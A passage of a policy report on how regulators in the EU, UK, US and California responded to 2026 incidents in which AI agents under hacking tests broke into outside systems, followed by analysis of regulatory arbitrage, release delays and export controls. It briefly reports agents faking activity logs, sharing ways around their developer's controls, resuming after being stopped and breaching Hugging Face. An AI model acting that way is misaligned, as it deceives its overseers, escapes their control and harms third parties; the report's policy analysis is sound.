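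The new clause in the cyber bill may eventually help if ministers write regulations that cover developers. Ministers rejected a stronger proposal from members of the House of Lords to let the government order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres as a last resort. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain can't "simply turn AI off", because people elsewhere could still develop and misuse the systems (Mondaq, 2026). The July incidents partly support that answer, since a British order would have been hard to enforce against an American company's internal test.

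### Federal subpoenas in the United States

American authorities don't have this problem of distance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In subpoenas of about 50 pages each, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing. On 26 October it demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

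The FTC needed no new AI law to act on the incidents, and its powers don't depend on whether a model is on the market. But it must connect the incidents to consumer harm or misleading claims, which is awkward because the victims were organisations and the attacks came from tests. A case about marketing might be easier if the companies had told customers that their safeguards were better than they were. A more direct approach would be to hold developers liable for harm if the instructions they give agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, supports this, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

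The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can obtain an order requiring the company to change its practices, and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Even so, Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Broad powers also give the agency a lot of freedom over whom to pursue. Anthropic had warned investors that it would likely face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC then confirmed its demand for testimony on the day the company pitched its share offering. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

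The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office with the most relevant expertise, could not compel either company because it tests models by agreement. The FRONTIER Act would have made a difference because it would require developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

California already had a law on frontier developers' safety incidents, SB 53, but it didn't cover the OpenAI hack. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

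The law's provision on deception comes closer to applying, because it doesn't require an injury. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't seem to apply, since OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and an official could reasonably decide either way on whether it did.

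The public might not have learned much from a report anyway, because people can't obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The governor and legislators can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the state will begin publishing its own summaries in 2027.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to extend the law to training and evaluation (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 might have covered the hack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. On 18 November California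 recommended further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that gives governments evidence for later laws, but recommends that California make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. There is a good case for requiring reports of near misses too. By Küsters's account, OpenAI discovered that agents under test were sharing ways around its controls and tried to stop them, but the agents resumed within two days and eventually reached Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report its initial discovery, outside experts could have become involved before the break-in, provided they acted quickly.

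| Jurisdiction | Who could demand information | Who could order a change | Who could fine | Known action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office, though lawyers dispute its power over tests | The Commission, if the AI Act applies | The Commission, if the AI Act applies | Sent requests for information; was reviewing replies in October |
| UK | The Information Commissioner, if the case involved personal data and had a British connection | The Information Commissioner, on data protection only | The Information Commissioner, on data protection only | Ministers proposed a power to gather information on AI incidents |
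| US federal government | The FTC; criminal investigators | The FTC or a court | A court, usually only after a company breaks an FTC order or commits a crime | The FTC demanded documents and testimony |
| California | The attorney general, under general investigative powers | Nobody under SB 53; possibly a court under other state law | A court, if the attorney general proved a breach of SB 53 | Officials found no duty to report; the state recommended new laws |

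### Whether computer-crime and liability law would be enough

Governments might not need special powers over AI if ordinary law already punished break-ins and made companies pay for them. Computer-crime law has an advantage over the AI Act because it applies whether or not the software behind an attack is on the market. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

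But prosecutors would have trouble proving intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI set its models a hacking test, but nothing suggests that its engineers meant them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent.

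Negligence law is a better fit because liability depends on whether a company took reasonable care. Anthropic admitted that checking internet access before its tests and monitoring them live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A victim could use that admission, but only if it knows about the attack and has a loss worth suing over. Two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's tests did not know about the attacks until the company told them. Hugging Face did detect its attacker, but it now works with OpenAI on security and may not want to sue.

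According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls the claim completely without merit. The statute lets owners of computers or data sue if they have suffered a loss, so the nonprofit may first have to show that it has the right to sue. Liability law would work better alongside a reporting duty, because victims would then know whom to sue.

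### What the incidents mean for the three positions

The EU's experience supports having a central regulator, but with a wider statute than the AI Act. The AI Office sent questions to both companies about seven weeks before the FTC sent its subpoenas, and it has staff who work on frontier models. If the Act applies, the Commission can also order changes directly. But if the courts read the Act's testing exemption as Scannell does, having a specialist office won't make up for it.

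Supporters of the bottom-up approach can point to the FTC, which used an old consumer law to demand documents from both developers and testimony from Anthropic's executives. Britain also relies on existing regulators, but they could do much less because their powers are narrower and the developers are American. The approach therefore suits the country where the developers are based better than the countries that buy their models.

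California's law covered the right companies but defined a reportable incident too narrowly. Legislators could fix this by expanding the definition to include any serious loss of control, with or without an injury, and by requiring reports of near misses. They wouldn't need to regulate more companies or create a general AI regulator.

All of these incidents were break-ins during tests, and other failures would challenge the regimes in different ways. For example, the EU's testing exemption wouldn't matter if a flaw in a released model harmed hospital patients. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed their incidents themselves, so it's unclear from their cases whether any of these authorities would have discovered a break-in that a developer kept secret.

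## How regulatory arbitrage works

The legal consequences of the July break-ins varied by jurisdiction. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a laboratory test, and California required no report of the OpenAI hack because nobody was hurt. A company that studies these differences in advance can use them to decide where to train a model, when to release it and whether to sell it.

A company's choice depends partly on how it expects governments to respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold therefore describe regulatory arbitrage in *AI regulation* as a game with three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology. It usually begins with conduct inside its own borders, where its officials can gather evidence and enforce the law cheaply. Next, each company decides whether to comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules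 while still selling to customers in the first country. Lancieri and colleagues call this last option evasion, although it may be legal. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or tries to stop it, often by extending its law to conduct abroad.

Google Books got as far as the second step. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence in copyright law, and then showed short extracts to readers in Europe. EU copyright law didn't cover scanning done in America, so Google avoided liability for it.

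In another case, an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails that it stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it.

Rules on AI models are easier to evade than rules on cars. Customs officers can seize a car at a port, but a developer can supply a model over the internet from almost anywhere. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to extend their laws. Within one country, the outcome can be no regulation, full compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market.

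### The trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation

Governments could close many of these gaps by applying their laws abroad. But if many did so, a company would have to follow several laws at once, and some would conflict. It would have to pay lawyers to understand them all, and it might have to build regional versions of its product and lose economies of scale. Governments therefore have to weigh reducing arbitrage against the risk of fragmenting the market.

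Lancieri and colleagues derive four possible global outcomes. Which one occurs depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling the same product everywhere.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection law |
| International harmonisation | Differences are expensive, and governments are close enough to agree | Cooperation on competition law and mergers |
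| One regime's rules spread | Companies adopt a large market's strict rule everywhere, and other governments don't object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C iPhones after the EU required the connector |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Laws on online content, over which Google and Meta have withdrawn services from several countries |

For AI, they expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and some may accept worse models in return for more control over them. The framework gives no probabilities and allows any mixture of the four outcomes, so it is more useful as a list of what to look for than as a forecast.

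In a shorter version of the article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move to the United States. This incentive matters less for frontier AI than for other industries because most leading developers are already there.

### A race to the bottom or a pull upwards

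If companies can move easily, governments may compete for them by weakening regulation. Each government fears that a strict law will drive away jobs and investment, so all of them may end up with weaker laws than they wanted. Economists and lawyers call this a race to the bottom. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Ireland got the jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives.

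A government may weaken its rules because it believes a company might move, even if none does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI also told a British government consultation on copyright that companies make strategic decisions about where to train models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes that strict countries will lose out this way and considers China's reputation as an AI "wild west" largely a myth. OpenAI benefits if governments believe its warning, which is a reason to look for evidence that companies actually move.

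Other scholars predict the opposite. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict limits on car pollution. Carmakers wanted to sell in such a large market, so they built cars that met its standards, and other states adopted similar rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar "Brussels effect" for the EU. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two, and foreign governments may copy the rules into their own laws.

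Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, reworked Bradford's conditions and applied them to the first draft of the AI Act. A company is most likely to follow EU rules worldwide under five conditions:

- The EU market is large enough that leaving it would be expensive, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects.
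- EU officials have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- Customers don't readily switch to something else if the rules raise the price or make the product worse.
- Keeping a separate version for other countries costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

They found that the AI industry met most of these conditions. They estimated that the EU accounted for at least 15% of the global market, and multinational companies dominated the industry. Whether the industry met the last condition varied by rule, depending on how early in development a company would have to split its product in two.

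If a rule requires different training data, the developer may have to train a second model. But if a European rule only requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a chatbot, the developer can show the notice to European users alone. Tesla, for example, used an update to limit its Autopilot driving software in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected companies to follow many of the EU's rules worldwide for medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

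The draft EU AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models, so researchers who studied it could say only that frontier developers might follow EU rules abroad if compliance meant changing how they trained a model. The final Act does have such duties, and their effects outside Europe are likely to differ from one duty to another. A developer that makes a model safer for Europeans will probably sell the safer model elsewhere too, but it can choose to report serious incidents only to the AI Office.

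The two predictions apply to different situations. Governments have most reason to race to the bottom when a company can move the regulated activity without losing its customers. A large market raises standards when a company can't reach the customers there without following the rule.

### Rules on training, sale and use

A government that regulates only the models trained on its territory gives developers a reason to train elsewhere and sell the model into the country over the internet. A rule that applies to every model sold in the country removes this option, because the developer has to comply or give up the customers. A rule on how models are used applies to the organization using them, such as a hospital or bank, which can't easily move away from its patients or borrowers. Such a rule affects the developer only indirectly, if customers stop buying a model they can't use lawfully.

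The AI Act applies mainly to the sale and use of AI, so moving a data centre is a poor way to avoid it. The duty to have a copyright policy is a partial exception. Lancieri and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training took place, but a preamble has less legal force than the articles. A developer therefore still has some reason to copy Google's approach and train in America.

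The Act also covers a foreign company that sells nothing in the EU if people there use its system's output. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for lawful ways around this rule in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. For example, a company could run software outside the EU to assess someone in the EU, and an employee also outside the EU could use the result to make a decision about that person. The company could argue that only the employee's decision had reached the EU.

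A court might not accept this, since the preamble says that the rule on output exists to prevent circumvention. Google made a similar argument when it was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, claiming that the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, because the photographs showed Illinois residents and people had uploaded them from Illinois.

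### When a company complies, withholds or moves

An example with invented figures shows how these choices depend on cost. Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $100 million in a country with strict rules and $400 million in the rest of the world, before regulatory costs. Complying costs $30 million a year, however many countries it sells in. Customers elsewhere like the compliant model slightly less, so selling it worldwide would reduce profits outside the strict country by $20 million a year. The developer could avoid that loss by keeping a second version for those customers, for $35 million a year. It trains its models in the strict country, and moving the training abroad would cost the equivalent of $60 million a year.

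The table shows the developer's yearly profit in millions of dollars. A dash means the option would not free the developer from the rule.

| Case | One compliant version everywhere | Two versions | Withhold from the strict country | Move training abroad | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on sale, original costs | 450 | 435 | 400 | – | Comply everywhere |
| Rule on sale, second version costs only $10 million | 450 | 460 | 400 | – | Sell two versions |
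| Rule on sale, compliance costs $90 million | 390 | 375 | 400 | – | Withhold |
| Rule on training, compliance costs $90 million | 390 | – | – | 440 | Move |

In the first case, the developer starts with $500 million, pays $30 million to comply and loses $20 million in other countries. The remaining $450 million is more than it would make any other way, so it follows the strict country's rule everywhere, which is known as the Brussels effect. If the second version comes to cost less than the $20 million loss, the developer keeps both versions and follows the rule only in the strict country.

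Under a rule on sale, the developer withholds the model once compliance costs more than $80 million, because the total cost of staying then exceeds the $100 million it makes there. Under a rule on training, it moves once compliance costs more than $40 million, because complying then costs more than moving. If compliance costs between $40 million and $80 million, the same duties would therefore improve the model for customers everywhere if they applied to sale, but drive the developer's data centres abroad if they applied to training.

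The size of the market matters just as much. If the strict country were worth only $30 million a year to the developer, complying everywhere at the original cost would leave it with $380 million. It would do better to withhold the model there and keep $400 million. The British government argues against compulsory testing because it fears this outcome. But if the EU already required the same tests and the developer had passed them, a British rule would add little to its costs, and the developer would have no reason to withhold the model. A smaller country is therefore less likely to lose access to models if its rules match those of a larger one.

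A developer can also threaten to leave when it intends to stay. In the first case, leaving would cost it $50 million a year, so a regulator that knew these figures could ignore the threat. In practice, the developer knows its costs much better than the regulator does.

The example leaves out fines, damage to the company's reputation and the third step of the game. If the strict country later extended its training rule to sales, a developer that had moved would have paid to move and still have to comply.

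### Delay, internal use and new labels

Companies have options besides complying with a rule, withholding a product or moving elsewhere, and these options differ between a developer of frontier models and a small firm with one product. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. A start-up that sells recruitment software might try hard to avoid spending €400,000, but OpenAI would care much more about having to delay a release or change its model. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act by mid-2025, when much of it did not yet apply, so several of these methods are predicted from how companies have behaved under other laws.

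A developer can delay a release without giving up the market. In the example, a six-month delay would cost about $50 million in lost profit. The delay would be worthwhile only if it saved more than that, perhaps because the regulator issued guidance that made compliance cheaper or because legislators weakened the rule. A permanent withdrawal is harder to call arbitrage, since the company loses the customers instead of serving them under a lighter rule.

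A company can also keep a model for its own engineers and benefit from it without selling it. The AI Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and the wording doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to label ordinary product work as research, because the same team often does both and its research results can end up in products. They compare this with Japan's use of a scientific exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap, because its reporting duties for large developers also cover internal use.

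Companies can also try to avoid stricter rules by describing a product differently. The AI Act has stricter rules for a system meant for schools than for a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. A company could present its product as a general assistant and mention education as one of many uses. If a school used the assistant to grade exams, the Act could treat the school as the provider of a high-risk system and give it the duties that the company had avoided. The intended-use test in British medical device law creates a similar incentive.

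### Choosing a regulator within one regime

A company can find a more lenient authority without leaving the EU. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. For many American technology companies, that is Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues go too far in claiming that these companies "captured" the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement, since it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. But it did so only after its European counterparts overruled its plan not to impose a fine, so the choice of regulator did matter.

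The AI Act largely prevents developers from choosing their regulator for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on those models. Companies have more choice over who regulates the products they build on the models, although the 2026 amendment made it harder for a developer to avoid oversight by the AI Office by having a sister company make the product.

Companies can also exploit unclear boundaries between sectors. Machinery is now outside the AI Act's ordinary high-risk rules, so a manufacturer whose product could count as machinery or as something else has a reason to argue for whichever classification makes compliance cheaper. This incentive should shrink once the machinery rules contain comparable requirements for AI.

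National sandboxes may also encourage companies to look for the most accommodating regulator. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea for financial technology in 2016, and the AI Act requires every EU member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI. Member states hope that good sandboxes will attract AI companies, which gives their officials a reason to be accommodating.

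Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently and that companies may then choose the friendliest sandbox, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". The benefit to a company would be limited because, as Ahern also points out, a sandbox can't relax the Act's requirements, and completing one creates no presumption that the company's product complies. Some companies may avoid sandboxes altogether because they don't want to show officials confidential information.

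The problem is still mostly in the future, because member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year later than planned, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox for the products it supervises, which would give their makers an alternative to the national ones. The Commission can reduce the remaining differences by setting common rules for how sandboxes work.

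### Selling early to keep the Article 111 exemption

Companies can also exploit the date a rule begins to apply. Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. For recruitment software, the cut-off is now 2 December 2027.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that one lawful sale before the cut-off also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A company could sell its recruitment software to one employer on 1 December 2027 and then sell identical copies to a thousand others without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launched similar software on 3 December would have to meet them all.

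Critics noticed this incentive while legislators were still negotiating the amendment. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the exemption "a loophole" and thought it would encourage companies to rush the riskiest systems to market, because those systems would otherwise face the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, also feared a race to sell before the deadline. Their concern is reasonable, although companies would still have to follow older laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety.

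The exemption most benefits companies that rarely change their products. Recruitment software built on a frontier model may need a newer model within a year or two to stay competitive. If replacing the model counts as a significant change of design, the company will lose the exemption. It could keep the old model, but then employers would be using outdated software that had never met the high-risk rules. The exemption for public authorities' systems ends in 2030, even if nobody changes them.

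Frontier developers can't use Article 111 to keep a general-purpose model permanently outside the Act. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, and newer ones have had duties from the start.

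## Whether AI companies move, delay or withhold to avoid rules

Frontier developers have often released models late in Europe, or not at all, and regulation seems to have been the main reason. The evidence that they relocate to escape regulation is much weaker. Relocation would be closer to true arbitrage, because a company that moves can keep its customers.

### What happened to 375 releases

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never arrived, and used public sources to judge the most likely cause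 in each case.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for one model's web app | None |

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases. That total probably combines both markets, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. If so, a model that arrived late in both would count twice. They tentatively attribute 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, which leaves three cases. If the total covers both markets, regulation was the main obstacle in about 7.5% of 750 possible launches.

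The 71-day delay affected only the web app for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that then ranked highest on the research group Epoch AI's index of model ability. Software companies in the EU could build products on the model from the same day as their American competitors, so the delay mattered more to people who wanted to chat with Claude than to businesses such as hospital software suppliers.

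Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in similar form after Brexit, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Developers train models on vast numbers of web pages and posts, many containing information about people who have never dealt with those developers. For years developers couldn't be sure which legal basis, if any, covered this.

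Image, audio and live video features faced greater barriers than text, perhaps because they capture faces, voices and bystanders. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe* reports that video and screen sharing reached the EU only after an American launch the previous December. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK, and named Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant and Microsoft's Copilot among earlier products that had launched late.

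The EU and the UK differ despite having very similar data protection laws. GovAI's researchers think EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, the EU could have avoided some delays without changing the law, by answering developers' questions sooner.

These delays came mostly from a general privacy law that existing regulators enforce, the kind of law Britain relies on instead of an AI statute. A country that regulates bottom-up can therefore lose early access to a model without passing any law on AI.

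### Meta's higher rate

More than a quarter of Meta's releases reached the EU late or not at all. In 2024, Meta withheld its latest AI from the EU and blamed uncertainty over how to comply with the GDPR, according to the news site Space War. Regulators were also stopping it from training on Europeans' public posts, something Meta said its rivals had been able to do.

Meta also publishes the weights of many of its models, so it can't withhold them the way OpenAI withholds a product. Instead, its licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that could process images. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere built on those versions. This is closer to arbitrage than an ordinary delay, because the model could reach European users while Meta avoided offering it to European developers.

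Meta's rate could reflect the legal risk of its products, its dispute with regulators, or a wish to put pressure on them. These explanations are hard to separate using public sources. A company campaigning for weaker rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that would have happened anyway, and some of the 56 cases may rest on such claims. However, regulators had told Meta to stop using the posts, so its complaint had a real basis.

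### What the study can't show about the AI Act

The study provides little evidence about the AI Act's effects, because its data end in May 2026. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months by then, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August. Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' caution on this point, although the headline, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, sounds more definite. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays, which is weaker than finding evidence that it caused none.

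A percentage of releases also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. The four companies don't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, and these developers may respond differently to the same rules.

Even so, in the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, though the AI Act's duties already applied. This weakens the case that binding rules drive models away. Delays had become less common over the years. The researchers suggest that the companies had become more commercial, with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified the law.

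The British government fears that the country would lose access to models if independent testing became compulsory. The early 2026 figures are evidence against the broader fear that AI regulation reduces access, but they are not conclusive for Britain, because the AI Act doesn't require developers to pass a regulator's test before release and the EU is a much bigger market. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, says in Markeviciute (2026), *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take possible delays into account when they design and apply AI rules.

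### Launches since August 2026

The clearest delay since enforcement began affected a product rather than a model. On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. The launch excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which gave no reason.

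OpenAI launched dots in Europe on 2 December, 64 days after the first launch, according to El Español's *OpenAI lanza sus 'dots' en Europa* (2026). HeadTopics' *OpenAI despliega su agente Dots en Europa con capacidad de compra*, a summary of a story in the Spanish newspaper Expansión, reports that OpenAI had spent the time making sure dots complied with European data protection rules.

That explanation is plausible, because an agent that reads a user's email also handles information about everyone who has written to that user. The list of excluded countries fits too. It includes Britain and Switzerland, which have data protection laws but aren't covered by the AI Act, so the AI Act alone wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from launching there in September.

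Meta and Anthropic were slower than OpenAI to bring similar assistants to Europe. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September, and Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview since 21 October, had not reached European consumers by early December. A company may limit a preview for many reasons, so Duet's absence is weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding European rules. Muse's absence is more suggestive, given Meta's record.

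The models themselves don't seem to have faced the same obstacle. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October, and its notes list no exception for Europe. Some European businesses had a problem with the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra had no EU data zone in September, which would matter to a hospital or bank that has to keep its data in the EU. OpenAI was struggling to meet demand at the time, so the missing zone may have had nothing to do with regulation.

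Enforcement had been under way for only four months, and the Commission had so far mainly asked questions. Being asked questions gives a developer little reason to leave, but it might consider leaving if the Commission ordered it to change a model or restrict its use.

### How Washington cut off two Anthropic models

The most sudden loss of access in 2026 resulted from a US order, not European rules. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that officials feared a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around the models' safeguards against hacking.

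Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The United States had previously restricted exports of the chips used to train AI models, but this was the first time it had applied export controls to a model.

By 1 July the Commerce Department had reversed its ban on Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) welcomes a reversal on Mythos but argues that such unpredictable policy is bad for security. OpenAI had come under similar pressure and planned to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners at first.

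A foreign hospital using Fable 5 lost access to it overnight, even if it had complied with its own country's law. No company had chosen to avoid a rule. Anthropic chose to shut out its American customers too, but only because it could not quickly separate them from the rest.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode pushed foreign customers towards models that Washington can't switch off. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls".

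The timing of these announcements is better evidence about marketing than about technology, because such models take longer than a day to train. Customers had also been moving towards Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the share of traffic going to open-weight Chinese models grew from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

GovAI's researchers now think that American national security policy may be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. If they are right, the British argument against compulsory testing is weaker, because although light rules can attract developers, they would not protect Britain from an order from Washington.

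### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

Developers have threatened to leave places whose rules they disliked. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Leaving the United States would mean moving the company itself, whereas leaving the EU would have meant giving up customers. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop such a move. According to the paper, a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, with it to escape American control. A company that moved its headquarters but kept renting American data centres would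 still depend on suppliers that the US government can order to stop serving it.

The president could use the Export Administration Regulations to stop a company from moving controlled chips abroad, because taking them out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them. After declaring an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and violators could go to prison.

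A frontier developer also could not leave in secret. It would need to move millions of chips, while chip smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know about the plan, along with the banks and shipping companies that carried it out.

The company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but it would need new chips. Redwood expects the US government to pressure chip manufacturers, which rely on American equipment and software. Most large international banks would refuse to deal with the company because they want to keep doing business in the United States. By the time it had rebuilt, its competitors would probably be well ahead.

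The June directive strengthens this argument in one respect. It had been unclear whether export controls would apply to models as well as chips, and the Commerce Department has now used them to restrict access to two models. A government willing to stop foreigners from using a model over the internet would presumably also object to the company moving the weights abroad.

One objection is that the US government has been fairly relaxed about AI technology going abroad. It approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and American companies are building data centres in the Gulf. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and make foreign customers depend on them, while a developer's departure would do neither. The government can also stop the sales later, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

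People can also leave one at a time. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the US government did nothing to stop them. Redwood accepts that individuals can leave but doubts that they could catch up with their old employers from memory, without the model weights or enough chips. That seems right for the next year or two, though a steady loss of researchers could matter more over a decade.

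The courts might also limit the president. The emergency powers law has an exception for "informational materials", which judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exception covers model weights. The government could answer that it excludes some export-controlled material. A company that moved before a court had decided would be taking a great risk.

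The biggest gap in the argument is that a president with the power to punish a company for leaving may not want to use it. If Congress passed a strict law on frontier developers over the objections of a president who agreed with the companies, that president would have less reason to punish one that left. But Redwood thinks a departure would cause a political shock comparable to the defence company Lockheed Martin moving to Canada, and a president who disliked the law would probably still want the company at home.

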